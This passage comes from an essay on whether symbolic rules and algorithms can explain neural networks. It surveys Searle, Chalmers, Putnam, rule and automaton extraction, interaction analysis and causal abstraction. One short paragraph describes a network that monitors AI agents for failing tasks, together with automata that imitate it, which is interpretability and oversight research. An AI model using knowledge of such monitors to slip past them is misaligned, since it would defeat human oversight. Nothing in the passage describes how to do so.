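In 1980 Searle also disputed the claim that a program that answers questions about stories explains how people answer them. Matching answers would be poor evidence for this claim, since the lamp networks gave the same outputs by different steps. But this is a problem with the evidence, and it would be just as serious for a theory that didn't mention symbols.

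### Symbols with no internal structure

Some connectionists thought that their networks escaped Searle's Chinese Room argument because the networks don't manipulate symbols. Chalmers considers this conclusion hasty, because almost all networks run as computer programs, and Searle's axioms are about programs in general. But he argues that the intuition behind the Chinese Room is much stronger against some programs than against others.

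Chalmers distinguishes computational tokens, the items a program manipulates, from representations, the items that stand for something. In a typical LISP program, the same item is both. The program copies and compares the token ELEPHANT, and the programmer means it to stand for elephants. If the programmer renamed it APPLE throughout, the program would run the same way. Nothing in the token itself relates to elephants, so the computer seems to be in the same position as Searle with his Chinese characters.

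In a network with distributed representations, the tokens are single units and connections, but the representations are whole patterns. The internal structure of these patterns matters because each unit has effects of its own. If someone swapped the pattern for elephants with the pattern for dogs, the network would malfunction, and changing the weights to compensate would disturb its other representations. A LISP token is also a pattern of bits in the computer's memory, but the program always handles those bits as a block, and any other bits would work as well.

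Chalmers also thinks the third axiom is false as stated, because the brain follows physical laws that don't depend on meaning, and yet people have thoughts. He suggests a narrower principle, that manipulating atomic tokens is never enough to give those same tokens meaning. This principle counts against LISP programs and networks that use one unit per concept, but not against distributed representations.

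He doesn't fully endorse even the narrower principle, because a defender of symbolic programs can say that tokens get their meaning from their relations to one another. Networks seem to need a similar defence. If someone renumbers the hidden units and moves their connections with them, every pattern becomes a different list of numbers, but the network behaves exactly as before. The elephant pattern therefore can't owe its meaning to the particular units involved. The renumbering does preserve the pattern's similarity to other patterns and its effects on them. Networks have an advantage here, because their patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas overlap, while two LISP tokens are no more alike than any others. But this extra structure doesn't prove that the patterns have meaning in Searle's sense.

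### Symbols and observers

In March 1990, Searle presented a new argument that he said he should have seen ten years earlier. His Chinese Room argument assumes that a computer manipulates symbols, but *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (Searle, 1990) denies that this is a fact about the machine at all.

Searle argues that being a 0 or a 1 is not a physical property, because anything can serve as a computer if someone can treat its states as 0s and 1s. Engineers use voltages, but philosophers have imagined computers made of trained pigeons, or of cats, mice and cheese. A carburettor can also be made of different materials, such as brass or steel, but it has to produce a certain physical effect. Searle compares being a 0 to being a chair. Explorers might find a rock shaped like a chair, but it functions as a chair only for someone who uses it as one. Similarly, he argues, nobody could discover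 unknown sentences in the brain, because a sentence is a sentence only for someone who uses it. He considers the language-of-thought hypothesis incoherent rather than false.

Searle argues that if symbols exist only for observers, they can't cause anything, and a program has no powers beyond those of the hardware. He makes an exception for a person who consciously follows the rules of long division, because the rules guide the person's behaviour. He also admits that people explain what a computer does by naming its program, for example by saying that a key had a certain effect because the machine was running the text editor vi. He compares this to explaining why a book begins with happy families by saying that it is *Anna Karenina*. In his view, such explanations work because they refer indirectly to what the author or programmer intended.

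Nobody chose a trained network's weights to carry out a particular algorithm, so this indirect kind of explanation isn't available for whatever algorithm the network has learned. If Searle is right, a description of the network in symbols might predict its outputs but would not explain them.

Searle adds that, on the standard definition of computation, the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same structure as the program. Preston distinguishes this claim from the argument about observers and notes that Searle considered the argument about observers more fundamental. Searle thought a better definition could probably avoid the conclusion about the wall, but that symbols would still depend on an observer.

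### Putnam's construction

In 1988, the philosopher Hilary Putnam had described a detailed method for finding programs in walls and rocks. Chalmers (1996) explains how it works in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* Putnam assumes that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation from its surroundings is always changing it. Suppose a wall passes through seven groups of states between 12:00 and 12:07, one for each minute, labelled *w*₁ to *w*₇. The program to find in the wall controls a traffic light with three states, which goes from green to amber to red and back to green.

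| Minute beginning | State of the wall | State of the program |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | *w*₁ | green |
| 12:01 | *w*₂ | amber |
| 12:02 | *w*₃ | red |
| 12:03 | *w*₄ | green |
| 12:04 | *w*₅ | amber |
| 12:05 | *w*₆ | red |
| 12:06 | *w*₇ | green |

Now let "green" mean that the wall is in *w*₁, *w*₄ or *w*₇, let "amber" mean *w*₂ or *w*₅, and let "red" mean *w*₃ or *w*₆. With these definitions, the wall goes through the program's states in the right order. With other definitions, the same seven minutes would be a run of a different program, and a longer period could be a run of WordStar. Putnam concluded that every ordinary object implements every program of this type. If so, we learn nothing about a brain or a network from the fact that it implements some program.

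An online post, *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, points out that a list of whole numbers would work as well as a rock. The number 1 can stand for the first step of any program, 2 for the second, and so on, but this only lists the steps. Someone has to work out the traffic light's sequence first and then assign it to the wall, which contributes only a supply of different states. The construction is therefore useless as an explanation. Nobody can use it to predict which colour the wall will represent at 12:07, because *w*₈ doesn't stand for any colour until somebody assigns it one.

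### Chalmers's conditions for implementation

Chalmers argues that a system implements a program only if it would also have behaved correctly in other circumstances. If someone had slammed a door at 12:02, the wall's molecules would have moved differently, and the wall might have entered a state that isn't in the table. A real traffic light would still have changed from red to green. The system must also be able to correctly enter and leave any states in the program that didn't occur during those seven minutes, such as a flashing amber light for faults.

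Chalmers then shows that these requirements are still too easy to meet. Suppose an object contains a clock, which reliably goes through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Each position of the dial provides a new series of states to label, so the object has enough states to match every state of the program, including those that never occur. Such an object would implement every program that takes no input. He concludes that programs without input are too simple to be interesting, because they can only go through a fixed sequence.

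If the traffic light has a pedestrian button, its next state depends on both the button and its present state. A wall doesn't respond to a button this way. But Chalmers finds a loophole here too. One device might answer 0 to every number, while another checks whether the number is prime and then answers 0 either way. If the first device also has a dial and keeps a record of all its inputs, one can label its states so that it counts as implementing the second.

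Chalmers therefore requires the program's state to consist of several components, each in its own region of the physical system, which affect one another as the program specifies. For the traffic light, the colour, the timer and the memory of the button would each have a separate place, and changing only the timer would have to produce the effect that the program specifies. Only a system with the right causal structure can meet this requirement for a complex program, and walls don't have that structure.

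A system could still implement a computation trivially if each of its components recorded the previous states of all the others. With three components, it would become about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger within 100 steps, so no such system could exist in practice. In *Combinatorial-State Automata and Models of Computation*, Brown objects that Chalmers's formalism does not show algorithms clearly and allows any computation to be done in a single step. This is an important limitation for explanation, because a description could meet Chalmers's conditions without showing the intermediate steps.

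The requirement of separate regions is also a problem for neural networks. In a tensor product encoding, John and Mary can share all their units, yet one layer can still apply the rule that swaps the lover and the beloved. Chalmers accepts that his condition may be too strict and considers allowing components to overlap, but he shows that allowing arbitrary overlaps would make the requirement empty. Networks need a rule that allows some overlap but limits it, especially since any network can be mapped to any algorithm if the translation is unrestricted.

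In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Mark Bishop (2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim. He argues that over a limited period every open physical system implements the trace of a program, the series of states the program goes through on one run. Chalmers had already granted that Putnam's method reproduces a trace. It is hard to say whether events that never happen could affect whether something has a mind, but they certainly matter to explanation. Someone who says that a lamp is dark because both switches are on implies that it would light if one of them were off, and a trace contains no information about that.

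### Can a pattern explain anything?

Searle said in advance that stricter definitions of computation would not answer his main point. Chalmers replies that symbolic descriptions depend on an observer only in a weak sense. Most systems implement several programs, and people choose which one to talk about, but whether a system implements a given program is objective.

Searle accepts that someone might discover a pattern of events in his brain with the same structure as the program vi, and that the pattern could be used to predict later events from earlier ones. But he denies that it would explain how the brain works. He notes that a word processor simulates a typewriter very well, but nobody thinks typewriters work by running word-processing programs.

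The comparison is fair, but Chalmers's conditions already account for it. A typewriter has no part that corresponds to the stored text in a word processor, and changing something inside it wouldn't have the effects that the program predicts. In the layer that swaps the lover and the beloved, by contrast, the rule predicts the effect of every change to the layer's input. The rule therefore explains the output, even though, as Searle says, only the activations physically cause it.

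Searle's own example of a good explanation shows that a pattern can explain part of a nervous system without an observer who uses it. He cites a 1959 study of the frog's visual system to show that nobody looks for a program once they understand the biology. But the passage he quotes describes nerve fibres as "contrast detectors", which respond to the sharp edge of an object whatever the object's shape. This describes what the fibres respond to, so it would also be true of an artificial fibre with completely different chemistry. The study contains no symbols or rules, so it is not evidence for symbolic explanations in particular.

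### What a symbol is about

Even if a system has exactly the structure of a program, that structure may not settle what its symbols stand for. Searle imagines treating the characters in the Chinese Room as chess moves, while someone looking through the window takes them for stock market predictions. He says there is no limit to such interpretations. This seems exaggerated for a long conversation, because the supposed chess moves would have to make up legal games. An observer could ensure that only by choosing a meaning for each character as it came along, which is the same method Putnam uses. But small structures can fit several subjects equally well.

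In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad used the name "symbol grounding problem" for the question of how symbols could have meaning for the system that uses them and not just for the people who interpret them. He compared a computer to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, in which every definition leads only to more characters. His solution was to tie the basic symbols to non-symbols, such as sensory images.

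Chalmers divides the problem into causal grounding and internal grounding. Causal grounding connects a representation to things in the world, for instance by ensuring that real dogs activate the representation DOG. Internal grounding gives the representation enough internal structure to carry meaning, as a distributed pattern might. Causal grounding is usually enough to explain behaviour. If a robot has a state that occurs when a dog is near and that makes it stop, we can say it stopped because it detected a dog, whether or not it understands what a dog is. For a language model that reads only text, the corresponding claim would be about mentions of dogs.

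The names programmers choose can make this connection look stronger than it is. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticised AI researchers for giving parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL. He recommended calling a program's main loop G0034 instead and trying to convince someone that G0034 carries out some part of understanding. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell later listed such misleading names among the common fallacies in thinking about AI, as *wishful mnemonics* (2023) recounts. The essay *Truly Part of You* discusses another of McDermott's examples, a program that stores the fact that happiness is a state of mind by linking the tokens HAPPINESS and STATE-OF-MIND. Renaming STATE-OF-MIND to G1073 doesn't change how the program runs, but the program no longer seems to know much about happiness.

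The same warning applies to researchers who label parts of a network. Calling a unit "deception" doesn't explain anything until someone shows what activates the unit and what it does.

Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, takes this further. He considers a small causal diagram in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make a pavement wet and therefore slippery. The labels make the diagram easy to understand, but the mathematics doesn't use them. The same diagram could describe how the season affects bedroom temperature and exercise, which both affect sleep, which affects work the next day. Wentworth thinks that interpreting a system mainly means finding out what its internal parts correspond to in the world. Without the labels, this is the same problem for a logical or probabilistic model as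 for a neural network. He sees an advantage in networks, because their units have no names to give people a false sense of understanding.

Several people objected in the comments on his post. One reviewer agreed with the main point but thought the title too strong, because a model with five unlabelled numbers is clearly easier to interpret than one with 5,000. Between a model with a trillion numbers and one with a quadrillion, the difference hardly matters, because neither is readable. Another commenter said the real obstacle to interpretation is learning. A person who builds a network by hand and decides what each unit will mean can make it easy to interpret, as the hand-set lamp network shows.

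Another objection was that a probabilistic model comes with a known method of inference. If researchers discovered that a neural network was applying such a method to a huge set of unlabelled variables, they would have made a lot of progress, even without knowing what the variables meant. Wentworth partly accepted this. Knowing the method helps explanation, because researchers would have the rules and lack only the meanings of the symbols.

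One commenter, who works on probabilistic programming, also pointed to large, readable symbolic models, such as the game engine Unity and the software Pixar uses to simulate light. People wrote these systems piece by piece, and each name describes what its author made the code do. Wentworth's critics and defenders disagreed about whether a system that learns its own symbolic model of the whole world could also be readable. One of them expected such a model to be perhaps a billion times more complicated than today's readable examples, with no programmer to name its parts.

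## What an explanation of a network must achieve

People who disagree about whether symbols can explain a network often want different things from an explanation. Fodor and Pylyshyn required the symbols to cause the behaviour, Smolensky accepted rules that hold only approximately, and Searle denied that predicting events is enough to explain them. The same set of rules can meet one of these standards and fail another.

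### Five standards

An explanation of a network might have to do any of the following:

1. Match outputs: it gives the same answers as the network. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which it does so.
2. Match internal steps: the network goes through stages that correspond to the stages of the explanation.
3. Cover the whole range of inputs: it holds for everything the network might receive, including rare and strange inputs, and not just for a test sample.
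4. Be short enough to understand: a person can read it and work out what follows from it.
5. Predict the effects of changes: it gives the right answer about what would happen if someone altered the input or a part of the network.

The trained lamp network is small enough to check against all five. Its hidden unit turns on when neither switch is on.

| Explanation of the trained lamp network | Outputs | Steps | All inputs | Short | Effects of changes |
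|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lamp lights when exactly one switch is on | Yes | Not covered | Yes | Yes | Right for the switches only |
| A hidden unit detects "both on" and keeps the lamp off | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Wrong for the hidden unit |
| A hidden unit detects "neither on" and keeps the lamp off; two switches together also keep it off | Yes | Roughly | Yes | Yes | Roughly right |
| The full list of weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for a network this small | Yes |

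Forcing the hidden unit off while both switches are on distinguishes between two explanations that predict the same output for every input. If the unit were detecting "both on", the lamp should light, because nothing would be holding it off. In the trained network the unit is already off, so the lamp stays dark.

A list of a language model's billions of weights still meets four of the standards, but nobody could understand it. A shorter explanation usually fails to meet one of the other standards. The rules for Riley and Smolensky's circuit network, for example, are short but fail when a problem contradicts itself.

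### Patterns, compression and causes

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended short, imperfect descriptions in *Real Patterns* (1991). He argued that data contain a real pattern if they can be described more briefly than by listing them in full. One of his examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. Five cells can form a "glider", which moves one square diagonally every four steps. Someone who spots a glider can predict that it will be 100 squares further along after 400 steps, without tracking individual cells. The prediction fails if something is in the way. Gliders explain a good deal of what happens on the grid, even though they aren't part of the game's rule.

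Dennett added that two people can reasonably describe the same data in different ways, one using a simple pattern with many exceptions and the other a complicated pattern with few exceptions. A symbolic description of a network could therefore capture a real pattern even if, as Smolensky thought, it is never exactly true.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also connect understanding with compression, but they point out that compressing a file doesn't generally make it easier to understand. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that the activations it gives for each layer closely match the network's over some range of inputs.

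A complete copy of the network would satisfy the second definition, so the definition is useful only if explanations must also be short. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand the algorithms learned by networks that generalise, and call this conjecture the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. It implies, in effect, that the same explanation can match the internal steps and still be short. They think the search for mechanisms is hopeless unless this is true. Their definition also applies to rules about switches or letters only after those rules have been translated into statements about activations, and formal tests of internal steps depend heavily on which translations they allow.

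The philosopher James Woodward argues that explaining an outcome means showing how it would have been different if certain other things had been different. The relevant changes are interventions, which alter one factor and affect the outcome only through that factor. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't bring rain, so the barometer doesn't explain the storm. Similarly, a rule extracted from a network could predict its behavior reliably only as long as nobody intervenes on the network. Williams and colleagues cite Woodward when they argue that a description of a mechanism is valuable because it shows how to change or control what the mechanism does.

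Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each network has a single correct explanation. Williams and colleagues disagree, because scientists describe mechanisms that contain other mechanisms. One biologist treats the firing of a neuron as a single event, while another explains it by the opening and closing of channels in the cell's membrane, and neither description is the only correct one. Williams and colleagues think the best way to divide a network into parts depends on whether someone wants to control its outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception.

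This seems right, so a claim to match a network's steps should specify a level of detail. One step in a symbolic explanation may correspond to thousands of multiplications. But some explanations are false at every level of detail, including the one that describes the trained lamp network as having a unit that detects "both on".

### Brevity depends on the vocabulary

Suppose a unit adds up three inputs, A, B and C, each 0 or 1, and turns on if the sum exceeds 1.5. It therefore turns on when at least two inputs are 1. Written with only AND and OR, this rule is "(A and B) or (A and C) or (B and C)", which is still easy to read.

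Now give the unit 20 inputs and a threshold of 9.5. "At least 10 of the 20 are on" is still one line. As a list of AND-clauses joined by OR, the rule needs a clause for every way of choosing 10 inputs out of 20, and there are

20! ÷ (10! × 10!) = 184,756

of these. None of the clauses is redundant, because any ten inputs might be the only ones that are on. A person who read one clause a second would need more than two days to finish.

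The two units work in the same way, and anyone who can count can understand both. So a claim that a unit has no short symbolic explanation always depends on which vocabulary is allowed. But new words need some restriction, because if a researcher could coin a word that means "whatever makes this network answer yes", every network would have a one-word explanation. A fair requirement is that people already understand the word, as they do with words for counting, or that it also helps to explain other things.

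Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, explain units with rules of the form "at least M of these N inputs are on". These M-of-N rules suit networks well because each is itself a unit with equal weights and a threshold. But they score a rule's complexity by writing it out in AND and OR. They multiply M by the number of clauses to get the rule's length, then compare the logarithm of that length with that of the longest M-of-N rule the unit could have. On their scale from 0 to 1, "at least 2 of 3" scores 1 for a unit with three inputs, and "at least 10 of 20" scores 1 for a unit with 20. Some rules they count as complex may therefore be easier to read than their scores suggest.

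### Extracting rules layer by layer

Researchers have tried to extract rules from trained networks for decades. Some methods use the weights, others only the inputs and outputs. Odense and d'Avila Garcez use both the weights and the activations, and explain one unit at a time:

1. They choose a cut-off above which the unit counts as "on". The best cut-off is the one that gives the most information about the network's final answer.
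2. They choose a cut-off for each input to the unit, this time according to how much it reveals about whether the unit is on. An input with a negative weight counts towards the rule when it is off.
3. They rank the inputs by the size of their weights and try every rule of the form "at least M of the top N".
4. They keep the rule with the lowest total of error plus β times complexity. The number β sets how much accuracy they will give up for a simpler rule.

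For one first-layer unit in a network that recognises clothes, the most accurate rule was "at least 5 of 13". Adding a mild penalty for complexity changed the rule to "at least 3 of 4". A heavy penalty reduced it to a single input, with about five times the error of the most accurate rule.

The method worked best on the final layer, which turns the last hidden units into an answer. With a small penalty, the rules became much simpler and lost little accuracy:

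| Network recognises | Agreement, β = 0 | Complexity, β = 0 | Agreement, β = 0.1 | Complexity, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0.03 | 99.9% | 0.024 |
| Handwritten digits | 99.6% | 0.7 | 98.7% | 0.06 |
| Clothes | 99.3% | 0.28 | 98.8% | 0.06 |

In the inner layers, they often found no rule that was both accurate and simple. The third layer of the digit networks was especially difficult. They suspect that many of its inputs individually matter too little to be included in a rule but together have a large effect, as one would expect from a distributed representation. They concede that a more thorough search might find better rules.

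The success in the final layer is also less complete than it looks. A rule such as "if at least two of units 14, 51 and 90 are on, the digit is a 7" is short because it leaves those units unexplained. Odense's doctoral thesis, *Layerwise Symbolic Knowledge Extraction from Deep Neural Networks* (2019), supplements the rules with pictures that show which parts of an image affect each unit.

A rule-based explanation of the whole network would feed the output of each layer's rules into the next layer's rules. Odense warns that errors would then build up. If the rules for each of four layers were right 95 per cent of the time, and any error spoiled the answer, the four sets together would be right only about 81 per cent of the time. The published results avoid this problem because Odense and d'Avila Garcez gave each layer's rules the network's true activations as inputs. The figures therefore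 describe the layers separately, not a full explanation from image to answer.

Odense concludes that networks and logical systems do not compute in fundamentally different ways. In most cases that matter in practice, some symbolic system can represent a network to any desired accuracy, but that system may be no easier to understand than the network. If this is right, it is much more useful to ask how long a symbolic description has to be than whether one exists.

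### Automata from recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates its state, a vector, after each one. Its natural symbolic counterpart is a finite automaton, which also reads one symbol at a time but has a fixed number of separate states. For example, an automaton that accepts any string of 0s and 1s without three 0s in a row needs four states. Three record whether the string so far ends in no 0s, one 0 or two 0s, and the fourth records that 000 has appeared.

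*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) extracts such automata with L*, a 1987 algorithm that learns from a teacher's answers to two kinds of question. The first is whether a particular string is acceptable, which a trained network can answer by classifying the string. The second, which a network can't answer directly, is whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if it isn't, what string it fails on.

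Weiss and colleagues therefore made a second, rough automaton by grouping the network's state vectors into regions, starting with a single region. They compared the two automata until they found a string that the two classified differently, then used the network to decide which was right. If the proposed automaton was wrong, L* used the string as a counterexample to revise it. If the rough automaton was wrong, they split one of its regions in two. The process ended when the automata agreed on all strings or time ran out, though full agreement does not prove that either automaton matches the network.

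The method found the correct automaton for each of seven standard test languages in under two seconds. Weiss and colleagues then trained networks on harder languages, each defined by a random automaton with ten states. Most of the extracted automata had 10 or 11 states, and on average they agreed with their networks on at least 99.8 per cent of random strings, even strings of 1,000 symbols. An older method, which splits the range of every unit in half, often produced more than 60,000 states for the same networks.

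We learn more about standards of explanation from the failures. One network had learned to recognise simple email addresses. It classified all 40,000 training examples and all 2,000 test examples correctly, so the description "it accepts simple email addresses" matched its answers on all of them. Within seconds, the extraction method found that the network also accepted "25.net" and "2hs.net", which have no @ sign. Weiss and colleagues could not find a small automaton that described what the network had learned. After about three minutes, L* proposed an automaton with 134 states, whose answers on the training examples were little better than chance.

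Another pair of networks learned to recognise balanced brackets. The extracted automata agreed with them on 99.98 per cent of the training strings. Those strings had brackets nested up to eleven deep, but the automata tracked nesting only to a depth of eight. The deeper strings must have been rare, because getting them wrong barely lowered the score. A fidelity score depends on how often each kind of input appears in the test.

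*Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) adapts the approach to the design behind language models, and *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) extends it to very large or infinite alphabets. These methods make automata applicable to more networks, but they do not make a high fidelity score more informative about any one network.

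### AND and OR interactions

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University makes a much broader claim, that a short list of symbolic patterns can reproduce the outputs of almost any well-trained network. Their method takes one input at a time, such as a sentence, and usually selects about ten of its words or phrases. Each can be left visible or masked, meaning replaced with a stand-in that carries no information. With ten, this gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of the sentence, and the researchers record the network's score for each.

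An AND interaction is an amount that the score gains or loses only when every word in a certain group is visible. If *u*(*S*) is the score with only the words in *S* visible, minus the score with everything masked, then the effect of the group is

*I*(*S*) = *u*(*S*) − the effects of all smaller groups inside *S*.

For the unit that outputs 1 when at least two of its three inputs are on, each pair of inputs has an effect of 1. When all three are on, the pairs' effects add up to 3, but the output is still 1, so the group of three has an effect of −2.

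The effects of all the visible groups always add up to exactly the network's score. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) includes a proof. But this is not specific to networks, because it is true of any table of 1,024 numbers, even random ones. The substantive claim is that only a few of the effects are large.

Ren and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of large effects from three assumptions:

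- No interaction involves more than a certain number of words.
- On average, the score does not fall as more words become visible.
- On average, the score does not drop too steeply as words disappear.

The limit is useful only if the positive and negative effects don't almost cancel. In tests on three language models, 85 to 90 per cent of sentences met the second assumption. The models had about 29 to 51 important interactions per sentence, out of 1,024 possible, while the proven limit was about 180 to 290. Sentences that didn't meet the assumption had more interactions, but still fewer than 80 on average.

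Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, add OR interactions, which take effect when at least one word in a group is visible. They assume only that the average score rises as more words become visible and that it rises smoothly. In image, language and 3D-shape models, the 100 largest interactions reproduced the scores for all the masked versions with an *R*² of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect fit. The theory is less conclusive than the word "prove" in their abstract suggests, because their limit on the number of interactions depends on how far positive and negative effects cancel, which they measured in real networks but did not derive.

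The assumptions exclude some very simple rules. If a network outputs 1 when the number of 1s in its input is odd and 0 otherwise, every group of inputs has an effect, and each input added to a group doubles the effect's size. The lamp with two switches is the smallest example, with effects of 1, 1 and −2. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this exception but consider the task untypical of classification. The rule "at least 10 of 20" is another exception. With AND interactions alone, 616,666 groups have an effect, and the largest effect is 92,378, although the output never exceeds 1. The average score isn't smooth either, because it jumps from 0 with nine inputs to 1 with ten. Interactions are therefore good for describing evidence that accumulates gradually, but very bad for describing "odd" and "at least ten", which people understand immediately.

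A more serious limitation is that the explanation covers only 1,024 inputs, all versions of one sentence with words missing. It doesn't predict what would happen if someone replaced "now" with "not", or used any other sentence. Some interactions recur. A list of 100 covered 83 per cent of the important interactions in photographs of people wearing glasses, and 69 per cent of those in 3D models of motorbikes. But a list of 100 weighted conditions about ten words doesn't simplify much for a human reader.

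The method also doesn't describe a network's internal steps. Zhang and colleagues say that interactions belong to the network as a whole, not to particular units. They found that different language models share many interactions, especially those involving one or two words, and take this as a sign that interactions are more fundamental than units. But if networks with different mechanisms have the same interactions, those interactions can't show which mechanism a network uses.

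The group has been fairly open about such doubts. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) acknowledges that no theory guarantees that an important interaction represents a meaningful concept. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) states that a little noise in the output can greatly change the extracted interactions, especially those involving many inputs. Zhang and colleagues also describe interactions as one possible way to represent what a network does, and say they are not fully equivalent to the function it computes.

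### What high fidelity leaves open

As the lamp networks show, a network need not use the rules that match its answers. In practice, researchers also measure fidelity on a sample of inputs, where a rule can match the network by relying on something that tends to accompany what the network relies on.

Odense and d'Avila Garcez made 1,000 images of digits with small alterations designed to fool a network, which got all of them wrong. When they replaced the network's final layer with extracted rules, the rules got 376 right. The rules and the network therefore gave different answers on at least 376 of these images, even though the most accurate rules for this layer had 99.6 per cent agreement with it on ordinary images. They present this result as an advantage of the rules, and it is one for someone who wants a sturdier classifier. But the rules are the wrong explanation of why the network was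 fooled, because they often classified the same images correctly.

A network's outputs still constrain its internal states. Suppose a recurrent network has read either "1" or "100", and the next symbol is 0. If it accepts "10" but rejects "1000", its state must have been different in the two cases, or it would have given the same answer. The network must therefore somehow make every distinction that a correct minimal automaton makes between its states. The automaton doesn't show whether the network stores the number of recent 0s in one unit or spreads it over a hundred, or whether it makes further distinctions that never affect its answers. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) gets closer to the internal steps by building an automaton directly from the network's hidden vectors, with each distinct vector starting out as a separate state.

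Behaviour can also rule an explanation out, as GPT-4's counting errors did. Williams and colleagues recommend studying errors and unusual cases for this reason.

### When matching outputs is enough

Many practical questions are only about what a network will do. Odense describes a system that predicted which hospital patients would survive, to help decide who could go home. It marked patients with a particularly deadly combination of symptoms as safe to discharge, because most such patients in the past had survived after doctors rushed them to emergency care. Reading the rule "patients with these symptoms can be discharged" would have been enough to stop anyone from using the system, whether or not the system contained anything like that rule.

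*PrefixGuard* (2026) describes a recurrent network that monitors AI agents and warns when a task is likely to fail, along with small automata that imitate it. The automata achieved over 90 per cent of the network's score on a measure of risk ranking, and raised 71 to 98 per cent of the network's alerts. An operator can follow an automaton's path through its states and see, for example, that a failed run entered a high-risk state at step 13 and returned to it at step 19. On one set of web-browsing tasks, however, as few as 37 per cent of an automaton's alerts matched the network's. An operator can measure such errors and decide whether to tolerate them without knowing how the network works.

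Rules that match outputs are riskier as a basis for advice. Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026), in *Symbols and Neurons*, point out that American lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit, and that extracted rules are easy to convert into standard reasons. But suppose a network relies on an applicant's postcode, and richer people mostly live in certain postcodes. A rule about income could match nearly all of the network's decisions, yet a refused applicant who got a better-paid job and reapplied from the same address would still be refused. The applicant needs an explanation that correctly predicts the effect of a change, and a rule can match past decisions without doing that.

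Stan and colleagues reviewed 273 studies, published between 2017 and mid-2025, that used symbols to explain or constrain deep networks. Of these, 79 extracted symbolic descriptions from trained networks. They found that short lists of rules and small decision trees often have high fidelity for tabular data, such as credit or medical records. For images, the rules tend to be either too long to read or limited to a small neighbourhood of inputs. Rules for a whole network can also miss what it does in rare cases, and they go out of date when someone retrains it.

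The studies evaluated their explanations in such different ways that their results are hard to compare. Stan and colleagues recommend that researchers report how many inputs the rules cover and how stable the rules are, as well as their fidelity. They also found very few studies with human subjects. Most researchers who claim that their rules are easy to understand have measured the rules' length but have not asked anyone to use them.

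## When a network counts as implementing an algorithm

Rules can match a network's outputs and still misdescribe its steps, so explaining those steps with an algorithm requires knowing when the network implements it. Chalmers required each component of the algorithm's state to have its own region of the physical system, which is too strict for networks that spread their variables over shared units. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, keep his idea that the causal structures of the algorithm and the system must match, but let variables share units.

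### Running and translating

A causal model is a list of variables, each with a set of possible values and a mechanism that computes its value from certain other variables. To run the model, one sets the inputs and computes the remaining variables in order. An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with another, usually a constant.

Geiger and colleagues use a puzzle that psychologists have given to infants, chimpanzees and pigeons. Someone sees two pairs of shapes and has to say whether the pairs are alike in one respect, namely that both match or both don't. Two circles followed by two squares gets a yes, and so does a circle and a square followed by a star and a triangle. Two circles followed by a star and a triangle gets a no. A circuit of three equality gates solves it:

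- B₁ is 1 if the first two inputs are equal, and 0 otherwise
- B₂ is 1 if the last two inputs are equal, and 0 otherwise
- C, the answer, is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal, and 0 otherwise

An experimenter who holds B₂ at 1 cuts it off from its inputs, and the answer then depends only on the first pair.

A network is a causal model too, with activations as its variables. Let τ be a translation from states of the network to states of the algorithm, and let ω translate interventions in the same direction. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention *i* that ω covers,

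τ(Run(network with *i*)) = Run(algorithm with ω(*i*)).

For a network to count as implementing an algorithm, running the altered network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the alteration and then running the algorithm with it. This condition applies to altered runs as well as the original one, so a record of a single run can't show that it holds. In the simplest case, each of the algorithm's variables has its own group of units, and the translation ignores the remaining units.

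Researchers usually use interchange interventions to test whether a network implements an algorithm. They run the network on a base input, but replace some of its activations with those it produces on a second input, called the source. The algorithm predicts the resulting output. Interchange accuracy is the share of trials in which the network's output agrees with that prediction, so it allows for partial matches. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) develops a general theory of such partial matches and describes many other methods of studying networks in the same terms.

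### A network that computes equality

Geiger and colleagues give a small network that the equality circuit describes. Let *a* be the size of the difference between the first two inputs and *b* the size of the difference between the last two. The first hidden layer has two units for each pair. One subtracts the second input from the first, the other subtracts the first from the second, and ReLU turns negative results into zero. At most one unit of each pair is therefore positive, and the two add up to *a* or *b*. The second hidden layer computes *a* − *b* and *b* − *a*, again with negative results set to zero, and also passes on *a* and *b* themselves. The output unit combines these four values with weights of 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99:

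output = ReLU(|*a* − *b*| − 0.99(*a* + *b*)).

The published paper prints the last two weights without a minus sign, but the network would then give the wrong answer for two mismatched pairs.

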